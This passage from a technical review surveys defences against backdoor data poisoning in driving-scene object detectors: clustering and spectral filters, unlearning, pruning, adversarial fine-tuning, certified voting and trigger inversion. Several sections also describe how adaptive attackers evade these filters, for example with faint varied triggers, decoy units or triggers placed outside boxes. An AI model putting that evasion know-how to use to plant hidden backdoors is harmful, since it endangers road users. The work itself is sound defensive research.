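| Poisoned share of flagged frames | about 8% | about 76% |

At a poisoning rate of 15%, a reviewer who opens a few flagged frames will almost certainly see the trigger, but at 0.5%, eleven of every twelve flagged frames are clean. For half of the flagged frames to be poisoned, the screen could wrongly flag at most about 0.4% of clean frames. Screening individual objects is harder than screening frames. KITTI has about 5.3 labelled objects per frame, so 16 poisoned cars would be hidden among about 17,000 objects, and with the same error rates, less than 2% of flagged objects would be poisoned.

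Kang and colleagues developed their ranking software because checking every label by hand cost too much. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) measured the working time needed to check pedestrian boxes in KITTI. Having 11 people answer one simple question about a box took 38 seconds in total, and the most thorough procedure took 125 seconds. At those rates, reviewing all the boxes in the 176 or so flagged frames would take between 10 and 33 hours. In a dataset of a million frames, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean roughly 2,800 to 9,200 hours of work. The cheap procedures in the 2025 study introduced more label errors than they removed, so saving money on review can make the labels worse.

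The reviewers would also have to look for triggers. If they only check whether the labels are correct, they will approve all 14 of the MIRAGE frames that the screen caught. Showing them the flagged regions side by side would help, because the poisoned frames share a trigger while the false alarms mostly have little in common.

A defender with plenty of data could delete every flagged frame, which in this example would remove about 5% of the clean data. The deleted frames would probably include many unusual vehicles and rare scenes, which are especially important for training a detector. On average, one or two poisoned frames would also remain. Parsons and Li tested poisoning rates only down to 0.1%, or three frames, so their results do not show whether one or two would be harmless.

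## Finding poisoned samples by their learned features

A poisoned frame that looks ordinary to a reviewer may still stand out in the features of a network trained on it. A defender can train a model on the suspect data, extract its internal features for every training sample, and remove the samples that form an unusual group. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining data and deploys only that one.

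This procedure depends on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in the model's internal features. The assumption is plausible when an attacker falsifies labels. If a stop sign with a sticker is labelled "speed limit", it still has the features of a stop sign, so the network must rely heavily on the sticker to predict the false label, while it can recognise a real speed-limit sign without the sticker. Almost all the evidence for and against the assumption comes from image classifiers.

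### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class into two groups and check whether one of them is poisoned:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the values in the last hidden layer, just before the network decides on a class.
3. Sort these feature vectors by class.
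4. Compress each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, because distances between very long vectors reveal little.
5. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every vector to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing.
6. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender must check whether either one is poisoned. In the most reliable test, the defender trains a new model without one cluster and uses it to classify the omitted samples. If the model assigns more of them to some other class than to their labelled class, the cluster is probably poisoned.

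Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation. Poisoned samples usually form a small cluster, while clean classes tend to split more evenly, although some split 70/30. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters separate, also takes little computation, but it failed on a mixed class of warning signs, where it was 0.09 both with and without poison.

The test by Chen and colleagues most relevant to driving used traffic signs cropped from video taken from a moving car and resized to 32 × 32 pixels. They added a sticky note to images of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. With 15% or 33% of the speed-limit class poisoned, clustering the learned features separated poisoned from clean signs without error. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, this method was 99.97% accurate, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

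They also averaged the images in each cluster. The average of the poisoned cluster showed a stop sign with a note on it, so a reviewer could recognise the attack without opening hundreds of files.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the samples in each class instead of clustering them. If r<sub>i</sub> is the feature vector of sample i, the score is

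s<sub>i</sub> = ((r<sub>i</sub> − mean)·v)²

The mean is taken over the class, and v is the top singular direction, along which the class's features vary most. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in the class, deletes 1.5 times that many samples, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the model from scratch.

Suppose a class has four clean feature vectors, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and a poisoned one at (5,5). The mean is (1.4, 1.4), and the vectors vary most along the diagonal, so v = (1,1)/√2. The poisoned vector differs from the mean by (3.6, 3.6). Its projection onto v is 7.2/√2, or about 5.1, which gives a score of 25.9. The highest clean score is 3.9, for (0,0). The signal disappears as the poisoned vector moves in among the clean ones:

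| Poisoned vector | Its score | Highest clean score |
|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| (2,2) | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| (1,1) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the filter would delete the clean sample at (0,0) first.

The poisoned share matters as well as the distance. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' averages lie a distance Δ apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. With few poisoned samples, that contribution may be too small to determine v. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the groups reliably if

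Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. At ε = 10%, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart. MIRAGE, the clean-label LiDAR attack, poisons 16 cars among roughly 17,000 labelled KITTI objects, or about 0.1%, and at that share the distance rises to 77σ. Filters may work at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary. Still, the required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer.

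Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, with a coloured pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In 9 of the 16 runs in their main results, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut ASR from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% of an unpoisoned model. The filter also worked after they merged cats and dogs into one class, which suggests it may also work for broad classes such as "vehicle".

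Subtle triggers can be harder to find by clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where the features of poisoned and clean samples do not separate well.

### An attack that blurs the two groups

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to get past their method. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) described one in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Their attacker adds the trigger to images from every class but relabels only some of them as the target class. The rest keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with other parts of the image rather than rely on the trigger alone to predict the target class. This brings the features of poisoned samples closer to those of clean ones.

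The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and a stronger one during the attack. The attacker also varies the training triggers between images, which keeps the poisoned samples from forming a tight cluster.

Qi and colleagues built two versions of the attack for CIFAR-10, each with 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the training set. The blended version overlays a random half of a faint picture's 16 tiles on each triggered training image, and the whole picture at test time. The patch version puts one of four semi-transparent patches on each triggered training image and uses two opaque patches together at test time. The blended version also includes about 150 triggered images with correct labels, and the patch version includes about 300.

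The four filters tested include SCAn and SPECTRE, two later methods that also analyse the features of each class. The table shows how many of the mislabelled poisoned samples each filter removed and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining.

| Filter | Removed from six ordinary attacks | Removed from blended version | ASR afterwards | Removed from patch version | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
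| None | – | – | 76.5% | – | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 62% | 10% | 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 69% | 0% | 95% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from the ordinary attacks, so its failure against the adaptive ones is the clearest evidence against latent separability. Activation clustering was unreliable even against ordinary attacks. It removed none of the poison from two of them, probably because only about 3% of the target class was poisoned, compared with at least 9% in Chen and colleagues' tests.

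The attack needs both the correctly labelled images and the weakened, varied triggers. When the blended version left out the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison, and ASR after retraining was 9%. Without the weakened and varied triggers, the backdoor succeeded only 52% of the time even before filtering. The attack also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used about 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150.

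An attacker could adapt this approach to driving data by leaving the correct boxes on some cars that carry a trigger, and by using a smaller plate during data collection than on the road. The roof-object and rear-window attacks poison more than 500 scans, which may be too many to hide this way. Qi and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unknown how many poisoned samples could be hidden in an object detector's training data.

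Some clean-label attacks evade the filters without these measures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures filter on a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter was given the poisoned class and set to flag 135 images, but it found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes.

However, filters can sometimes find poisoned samples even when their labels are correct. One of the six ordinary attacks in Qi and colleagues' comparison was a clean-label attack, and SPECTRE removed all of its poisoned samples. Spectral signatures removed 94% of them, but ASR was still 41% after retraining. The few poisoned samples that a filter misses can therefore keep a backdoor working, although they were nearly harmless in Tran and colleagues' tests.

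*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin et al., 2023) looks for subsets of the data where training on one does not help a model learn the others. Removing the suspicious subset cut the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Accuracy fell by 2% on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on GTSRB, a set of cropped traffic signs.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj et al. (2023) argue that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The trigger in CIS-BA, a person under an umbrella, is an example. Khaddaj et al. assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees under that assumption. Qi and colleagues' faint triggers and correctly labelled images probably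 make the assumption less likely to hold.

In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) still rely on latent separability but criticise measuring it with clusters or distances. Their method inspects trained models, so it does not tell a defender which training frames to remove.

### Choosing between frames, boxes and proposals

These filters need one feature vector per sample, but Parsons and Li say there is no settled answer on what should count as a sample in a detector's training data. The main options are the whole frame, each labelled box, and each proposal (a candidate box that the detector generates before it removes duplicates).

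Averaging features over a whole frame makes a small trigger harder to detect. If a frame contains ten cars and a trigger shifts the features of one by Δ, the average over the cars shifts by Δ/10. The normal variation of that average shrinks only by a factor of √10 if the cars vary independently, so the shift relative to normal variation falls to about a third of its value for the single car. Differences in weather and street layout make the shift even harder to detect. Frame features are better suited to detecting an attack in which one trigger changes every object in view.

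Box features are closest to the original methods. The defender extracts the features inside each labelled box and compares objects of the same class. This should work best when the attacker has changed the class of an object carrying the trigger. In CIS-BA, for instance, people are labelled as stop signs, so their features would appear among those of real signs. But stop signs are much rarer than people, so the poisoned group could be large enough that a test that flags the smaller cluster would fail.

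Poisoned samples with resized boxes are harder to find by their learned features. A car with MOBA's rear-window plate is still correctly labelled as a car, so the features that determine its class may look normal. The defender should also examine the part of the network that predicts box dimensions.

A disappearance attack that deletes boxes leaves the defender with no labelled box to examine. Proposals can still cover the unlabelled car, but they far outnumber labelled boxes. At 1,000 proposals per frame, a training set of 3,260 frames produces about 3.3 million feature vectors. Most come from the background, which ranges from walls to trees, so an unusual vector is weak evidence of poisoning. Wang and colleagues also use proposals, but to judge a finished model rather than to find poisoned training samples.

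A more targeted option is to extract the suspect model's features wherever the independent detector used to audit the labels finds a car, then compare labelled and unlabelled cars. Cars that an attacker removed from the labels should share the trigger, unlike cars that annotators missed by accident. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

### Evidence from detection data and point clouds

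Liezenga and colleagues tested a feature-based filter, PaDiM, on object-detection images, and it performed poorly. PaDiM learns the normal range of features at each position in an image and flags deviations. Its AUROC was 0.64 on COCO, 0.56 on VOC and 0.54 on their vehicle images, compared with at least 0.94 on all three for their own method, AutoDetect.

The PaDiM result is only weak evidence against latent separability. PaDiM used a network pre-trained on other images, so there was no reason to expect it to respond strongly to the trigger, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures use a model that has learned the backdoor. PaDiM also works best when all images look alike, but street scenes vary.

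Memory can be another obstacle. PatchCore, a similar method that stores features from many positions in each image, needed more than 100 GB on COCO and VOC, so Liezenga and colleagues used only 5% of the training images. A defender who stores a vector for every proposal could run into the same problem.

The closest LiDAR test is in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024), which attacks classifiers of single objects from KITTI. The trigger adds the same amount to the reflected intensity of points scattered across an object and leaves their positions unchanged. With 5% of the samples poisoned, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. Spectral signatures could not separate 500 poisoned samples from 3,000 clean ones because both groups received similar scores. MOBA's plate also changes intensity, but in one compact area, which might produce a more distinctive feature.

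Nobody appears to have tested a feature-based filter for poisoned samples on complete LiDAR driving scenes, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Parsons and Li expect such filters to do poorly against MIRAGE because its labels are correct and its trigger shares a feature vector with harmless parts of the scene, but they did not test one. Their argument that the harmless parts dilute the trigger is convincing for whole frames but less so for individual boxes, where MIRAGE's 1,000 extra points outnumber those on an average car. The small number of poisoned cars is probably a greater obstacle to filtering than dilution.

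### Removing flagged objects

Spectral-signature filtering deletes a fixed number of samples whether or not the data is poisoned. In Qi and colleagues' tests on an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, the filter removed 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. In a KITTI training set with about 17,000 objects, the filter would flag about 255 of them if the limit were set at 1% poison per class. Even if it caught all 16 of MIRAGE's poisoned cars, about 94% of the flagged objects would be clean. Screening before training has the same problem when poison is rare.

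Large datasets may tolerate such losses. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) removed the most suspicious 10% of a web dataset of images and captions without much effect on clean performance. Driving datasets tolerate removal less well if the flagged objects include most examples of a rare road user.

Deleting a flagged object is also riskier than deleting an image from a classifier's training set. If the defender removes only its bounding box, the car and its trigger remain in the scene as unlabelled background. The new detector could then learn to ignore cars with the trigger, which would be a disappearance backdoor created by the defender. It is safer to remove the whole frame, cut the object's points out of the scan, or exclude the region from the training loss. Removing whole frames is simplest, but 255 flagged objects could mean losing up to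 255 of 3,260 frames, or 8%.

Defenders can sometimes correct falsified labels instead. Chen and colleagues gave poisoned digits their original labels and continued training the same model. After 14 passes through the corrected samples, the error rate on a test set of clean and triggered digits fell from about 33% to below 2%. Retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. This repair works for changed classes and resized boxes if the defender can recover the correct labels. MIRAGE's labels are already correct, so the defender would have to remove the trigger or the whole frame.

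## Training on suspect data and repairing a backdoored detector

Screening can leave some poisoned samples in the training data, and a company that buys a finished model may never see that data. A defender who controls training can make the model unlearn the backdoor, or train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. A buyer with a small set of clean images can try to repair the model. Most of the evidence again comes from image classifiers, but researchers have also tested repairs on camera detectors and on one model that fuses camera and LiDAR.

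### Unlearning what the model learns fastest

A network usually learns a backdoor faster than its real task, because the same trigger predicts the false label in every poisoned sample. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell much more gradually.

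Their defence builds this difference into training:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, train normally on samples whose loss is above 0.5, but push the loss back up whenever it falls below that value. Clean samples stay near 0.5, while many poisoned ones drop well below it.
2. Set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 passes, lower the loss on the other 99% and raise it on the isolated 1%.

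Most poisoned samples remain in the 99%, but the third step breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 98% to 8%. Across five attacks on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, it fell from 99% to 7%, and accuracy dropped by less than 2 points. Triggers blended into the whole image were harder to remove, and one of them still worked 25% of the time on GTSRB. The method also reduced ASR to below 1% for two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, in which the poisoned samples keep their correct labels.

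The method assumes that the poisoned samples far outnumber the isolated ones, but MIRAGE poisons only 16 of 3,260 frames. Isolating 1% of the frames would set aside 33, at least 17 of them clean, and training would then push the model away from correct answers on ordinary scenes. Isolating fewer frames would avoid this, but the defender does not know the poisoning rate.

In a detector, the loss on a frame combines the errors on all its objects, so a clean scan of one nearby car on an empty road may have a lower loss than a poisoned scan of ten distant cars. Measuring the loss for each box would help, except where the attacker has deleted the box. The unlearning step also relies on a single target class, but attacks that resize boxes or make objects disappear do not have one.

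An attacker who knows the defence could try to make the backdoor slower to learn. Li and colleagues argue that this would weaken the attack or require more poisoned data. Qi and colleagues' later attack on classifiers casts some doubt on that argument, because it includes correctly labelled images that carry the trigger and still needs only 150 mislabelled ones.

*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) reverses the procedure. The defender identifies some clean samples, makes a model unlearn them, and retrains it on the rest. This deliberately produces a backdoored model, which the defender uses to separate poisoned samples from clean ones before training the real model. The method needs no trusted clean dataset, but it too is for classifiers.

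### Removing units that stay idle on clean data

Fine-pruning repairs a trained model using only clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that backdoors often use network units that are nearly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean data through the model, records the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer, and removes units, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data drops too far. The defender then fine-tunes the model by training it briefly on clean data.

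Fine-tuning alone often fails because clean inputs barely activate the backdoor's units, so training on them changes those units' weights very little. In a speech-recognition test, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 77% to 44%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning cut it to 2%. In a face-recognition model, pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the rate from 100% to 0%.

The third test used Faster R-CNN, an object detector, trained to find traffic signs. A sticky note on a sign made the detector misclassify the sign. Fine-pruning reduced ASR from 99% to 29%, while fine-tuning alone reduced it only to 92%.

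Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also designed an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean model, removes its idle units, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the idle units back as decoys. Pruning alone removes mostly decoys. On the face-recognition model, it did not stop the attack until clean accuracy fell below 23%. Pruning followed by fine-tuning still removed the backdoor from the face and speech models, but on traffic signs it only reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 37%.

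Fine-pruning did much worse in later tests. When Li and colleagues applied it to their ten CIFAR-10 attacks, average ASR was still 75%. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attacker who edits the weights directly and avoids units that are idle on clean data. ASR for this attack stayed at 81% or higher even when the defender pruned enough to lose 5 points of accuracy.

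Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested pruning on three newer camera detectors: the convolutional FCOS and YOLOv5, and the transformer-based DINO. ASR for misclassification fell below 50% only after they had pruned more than 50–70% of the units, depending on the detector. By then clean mAP had collapsed, and the detectors were no better at assigning the correct class to objects with the trigger. Pruning made disappearance attacks worse, because a damaged detector misses more objects.

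### Adversarial fine-tuning for detectors

Dunnett and colleagues propose a repair that does not depend on idle units. A backdoored detector has learned a shortcut from the trigger to an error, so small image changes that fool it may exploit the same shortcut. Training the detector to resist those changes should weaken the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues know of only one earlier method for repairing backdoored object detectors. It works only on Faster R-CNN and needs examples that contain the trigger.

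The new method needs the model's weights and a small set of clean, labelled images. In the main tests, the clean set was about 5% of the training data, or 500 images for VOC and 100 for MTSD, a traffic-sign dataset. The defender does not need to know the trigger, or whether the attack changes classes or makes objects disappear. A defender who has already reconstructed a likely trigger could presumably train on that instead.

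The repair repeats these steps for 30 passes through the clean data:

1. Choose an object that the detector already finds correctly, favouring those with high confidence.
2. Change the pixels inside its box in 30 small steps, by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, to make the detector misclassify or miss the object.
3. Update the detector so that it finds the object correctly in both the original and the changed image.

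The second step has to work without knowing the attacker's goal. For each candidate box matched to the object, let s<sub>true</sub> be the score of the correct class, s<sub>other</sub> the highest score of any wrong class, s<sub>max</sub> the highest score overall, and τ the confidence threshold for reporting an object. The method defines one penalty for each possible goal:

L<sub>misclassify</sub> = softplus(τ − s<sub>other</sub>)

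L<sub>disappear</sub> = softplus(s<sub>max</sub> − τ)

Here softplus(t) = log(1 + e<sup>t</sup>), which falls smoothly towards zero as t becomes more negative. The first penalty shrinks as a wrong class approaches the threshold, and the second shrinks as every class drops below it. The method weights each penalty L in proportion to e<sup>−L</sup>, which favours the goal closer to being met. An extra term encourages a single wrong class to dominate, as in a real misclassification attack.

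Suppose τ is 0.3, the correct class scores 0.9 and the best wrong class scores 0.2. The penalties are 0.74 for misclassification and 1.04 for disappearance, so their weights are 57% and 43%. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, neither weight can exceed about 73%, so both goals always influence the search.

Dunnett and colleagues call this soft-branch minimisation. They compare it with a simpler version that changes the pixels to maximise the ordinary classification loss on the matched boxes.

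The third step adds a two-part loss to the usual detection loss on both images:

λ · average of [softplus(τ − s<sub>true</sub>) + softplus(s<sub>other</sub> − τ)]

The first part raises the correct class above the threshold, and the second pushes wrong classes below it. The constant λ was 0.01 for YOLOv5 and 0.1 for the other two detectors. The average covers only boxes matched to the chosen object. A detector's usual loss covers many candidate boxes, most of them background, which would dilute the correction.

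The tests used the BadDet misclassification attack and the misclassification and disappearance versions of BadDet+, the same group's stronger attack, which also manipulates the training loss. The table gives medians across detectors, attacks and five random choices of clean data. "Correct class found" is the share of objects with the trigger that the detector still reports correctly under misclassification attacks. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning is a variant of fine-tuning from classifier research.

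| Repair | VOC: clean mAP kept | VOC: correct class found | VOC: ASR | MTSD: clean mAP kept | MTSD: correct class found | MTSD: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 10% | 95% | 105% | 36% | 72% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 97% | 9% | 95% | 107% | 35% | 75% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 100% | 16% | 95% | 93% | 43% | 65% |
| Loss maximisation with the two-part loss | 95% | 57% | 25% | 95% | 91% | 6% |
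| Soft-branch minimisation with the two-part loss | 90% | 68% | 16% | 91% | 86% | 4% |

The improvement over methods borrowed from classifiers is large, but so is the loss of a tenth of clean mAP, which would take a detector from 60% to about 54%.

The repair also works less well against disappearance than against misclassification, which the combined ASR does not show. With soft-branch minimisation, ASR was 13% for misclassification and 38% for disappearance on VOC, and 1% and 25% on MTSD. The two-part loss raised ASR for disappearance on MTSD from 14% to 25%. If the same rates held on the road, a repaired detector would still miss 25% to 38% of the objects carrying a disappearance trigger.

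A detector repaired against a misclassification backdoor can still miss objects. On VOC, the repaired detector assigned the correct class to 68% of objects with the trigger and the attacker's class to 13%. These medians need not add up exactly, but they suggest that roughly a fifth of the objects received neither class. ASR alone therefore overstates how well the repair worked.

The method still helped with much less clean data. With 1.25% of the training data, ASR was 27% on VOC (about 125 images) and 11% on MTSD (about 25 images). On COCO, median ASR stayed below 33% with 1,000 clean images. Dunnett and colleagues also repaired detectors with MTSD images and tested them on photographs of real objects with physical triggers. The median results were similar, although the share of correctly identified objects varied more.

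At the reported speeds, repairing a detector with 500 images would take roughly one to two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor, so computing time should not be an obstacle.

Dunnett and colleagues report no test against an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could put the trigger outside the object's box, where the repair never changes any pixels. An umbrella above a person, as in CIS-BA, lies at least partly outside the person's box. An attacker who controls training could also make the detector resist small pixel changes but still respond to a large trigger, so the repair would find few useful examples.

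The repair also does not target phantom objects or resized boxes. Its search covers only changes in class scores, so a detector that shrinks a car's box but still classifies it as a car could remain largely unrepaired. The study also does not include LiDAR, where a defender would have to move, add or remove points instead of changing pixel brightness.

### Regularising and fine-tuning a fusion model

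*BadFusion* plants a backdoor through stickers in camera images and tests a repair on KITTI driving data. The attack targeted MVX-Net, a model that fuses camera and LiDAR data, and shrank the bounding boxes of cars with the sticker.

The repair first continues training with a weight decay of 0.5, which is 50 times the value used in ordinary training. This pulls all weights towards zero and should move the model away from the solution that contains the backdoor. Normal fine-tuning then restores accuracy.

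| MVX-Net | Clean mAP | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, before repair | 88.65% | 95.28% |
| After strong weight decay and fine-tuning | 87.22% | 93.05% |

ASR here is the share of stickered cars whose boxes shrank, so the repair barely affected the attack. The small loss of clean mAP suggests the model ended up close to where it started. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg suggested a similar repair, adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, and pointed out that enough noise would amount to training from scratch. A stronger first phase might therefore work, but it would need more clean data and computing time.

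*BadFusion* does not specify whether the fine-tuning data was clean. If it still contained poisoned frames, the model could have relearned the backdoor. The test is therefore good evidence against using this method on suspect data, but weaker evidence against repairing a model with trusted clean data.

### Training in parts and taking a vote

All of these methods can fail against a new attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The defender splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and outputs the class with the most votes. A hash of each sample's contents determines which part it goes into, so an attacker who changes one sample cannot move any of the others.

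Adding or removing one training sample changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the margin between them by two. If the winner has n<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up n<sub>2</sub>, the result cannot change as long as the number of additions and removals is at most

(n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub>) / 2, rounded down.

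Ties go to the lower-numbered class, so if that is the runner-up, the defender must subtract one from the margin before halving it. The guarantee covers any change to the samples or labels, including changes by an attacker who knows the defence.

An altered frame counts as two changes, because the attacker removes the original and inserts a new version, which may land in a different part of the training data. MIRAGE's 16 altered frames therefore count as 32 changes, and the vote needs a margin of 64, or 65 if the tie-break favours the runner-up. With 100 models and two competing classes, a vote of 82 to 18 would give a margin of exactly 64, but each model would train on only about 33 of the 3,260 frames. Even if only 64 models were used and they all agreed, each would train on about 51 frames.

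Levine and Feizi found that accuracy on GTSRB, which has 39,209 training images, fell quickly as the parts got smaller. With 50 parts, the vote was 89% accurate, and at least half of the test images had a guarantee against 20 changes, or ten altered images. But a vote of 50 models can never have a guarantee against more than 25 changes, and 16 altered frames count as 32. With 100 parts, accuracy fell to 56%, and the median guarantee shrank to four changes because the models disagreed so often.

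The guarantee is stronger if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. With 400 parts, this version was 96% accurate on GTSRB, and 176 false labels could not change its prediction for at least half of the test images. By comparison, CIS-BA falsifies labels in 1,779 images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by training several models on each sample, but it also covers classifiers rather than detectors.

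Driving data might suit a split that assigns each recording drive as a whole to one part, using an identifier that the attacker cannot change. All the poisoned frames from one drive would then affect a single vote, and a margin of only two or three votes could be enough to make an object placed along one recording route harmless. This would not help against a contributor whose poisoned scans are spread over many drives, and each model would still train on data from only a small share of the roads.

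*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these defenses cover a backdoor trigger only if it would not fool models trained on clean data. MIRAGE's trigger may not meet this condition, since nobody has tested it on an unpoisoned detector. If it also hides pedestrians from clean models, the defense still guarantees that poisoning won't change the vote, but the vote will be wrong.

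The guarantee is hard to extend to detectors mainly because it counts votes for one class per input, whereas 100 detectors would return 100 different lists of boxes. The defender would first have to match the boxes that describe the same object, and a poisoned model could affect that matching as well as its own vote. Majority voting cannot determine box sizes either. Taking the median of each measurement would limit how far a few poisoned models could shift the result, but the proof would then have to cover the matching and the deletion of duplicate boxes.

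Running the models also takes a lot of computation. PointPillars processes 62 scans a second, so 100 copies sharing the same hardware would process only about 0.6 scans a second, while a typical LiDAR records ten.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) avoid the vote in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* by training a single model. After every update, they calculate an interval that contains each weight's value under any permitted change to the data. They use the final intervals to derive an upper limit on the backdoor's success. The method also covers models that output numbers, which is closer to predicting box dimensions, and one of the test datasets comes from autonomous driving. However, the intervals can be much wider than necessary, partly because the calculation allows a different worst-case set of poisoned samples for each weight.

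Nobody appears to have extended either kind of guarantee to a detector's full list of boxes, or to LiDAR driving scenes. Abbasi and colleagues list certifiable defences among the persistent gaps across computer vision.

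## Inspecting a trained detector for a backdoor

A buyer who never sees the training data can still inspect the finished detector. If the buyer has the weights, they can try to reconstruct the trigger. Otherwise, they can look for side effects of poisoned training in the boxes the detector produces on clean images.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, established the standard form of trigger inversion, the search for an unusually small pattern that moves any image into one class. For each class c, the defender looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

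average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), c) + λ·Σm

over a few clean images x. L is low when the model assigns the stamped image to class c. Σm adds up the mask over all pixels, and λ is the price per pixel. Gradient descent adjusts m and p together, which requires access to the weights.

The defender then compares the mask sizes across classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the test as

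anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826·MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor. If five classes need masks of 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels, the median is 100, the MAD is 5 and the index is 80/7.4, or about 11. The class with the 20-pixel mask is the suspected target.

Both the penalty on mask size and the anomaly index in this procedure assume that the trigger is small. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses a penalty weight of λ = 0.02. If a trigger raises the probability of the target class from 0.01% to almost 100%, L falls by about 9.2. With the mask summed over pixels, that reduction offsets the penalty for at most 460 fully covered pixels, a patch about 21 pixels square. The 50-pixel patch from the DETOUR tests covers 2,500 pixels, so the search would reject it unless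 a fragment also activated the backdoor. A lower λ allows larger masks, but the anomaly index still flags a class only if its mask is unusually small.

The search for a trigger can fail even when the trigger is small. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that the search can get stuck before it finds a patch, and that it sometimes finds a pattern that works almost perfectly for a clean class. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), the backdoor in an image classifier needs several trigger parts to appear together. Neural Cleanse found large masks for arbitrary classes, and it still missed the true target when the researchers capped the mask at 2% of the pixels. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that these methods work against reusable patches but work poorly against triggers that change from image to image and backdoors written directly into the weights.

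### Adapting the search to detectors

A detector returns thousands of candidate boxes, and a trigger may affect only a few of them. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examined a backdoored model that placed 84 candidate boxes around the attacked object, of which the real trigger changed only ten. For a box that gives the target class a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup>, the loss is 23. If all 84 boxes start at that loss, a trigger that fully converts ten of them to the target class lowers the average only to about 20, which gives little indication that the search has succeeded.

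Disappearance attacks cause the opposite problem. Most boxes around an object already count as background, so the average loss is low before the search has found a trigger. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the loss fell below 0.1 even though the reconstructed trigger hid no objects.

Django therefore gives a box more weight if it overlaps the object well and if its confidence in the target class is near the peak of a bell curve. The peak starts at 0.1 and shifts during the search. This favours boxes that are close to flipping and reduces the weight of those that have already flipped. Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 camera models with misclassification and disappearance backdoors, and its AUROC was up to 0.38 higher than that of six other scanners.

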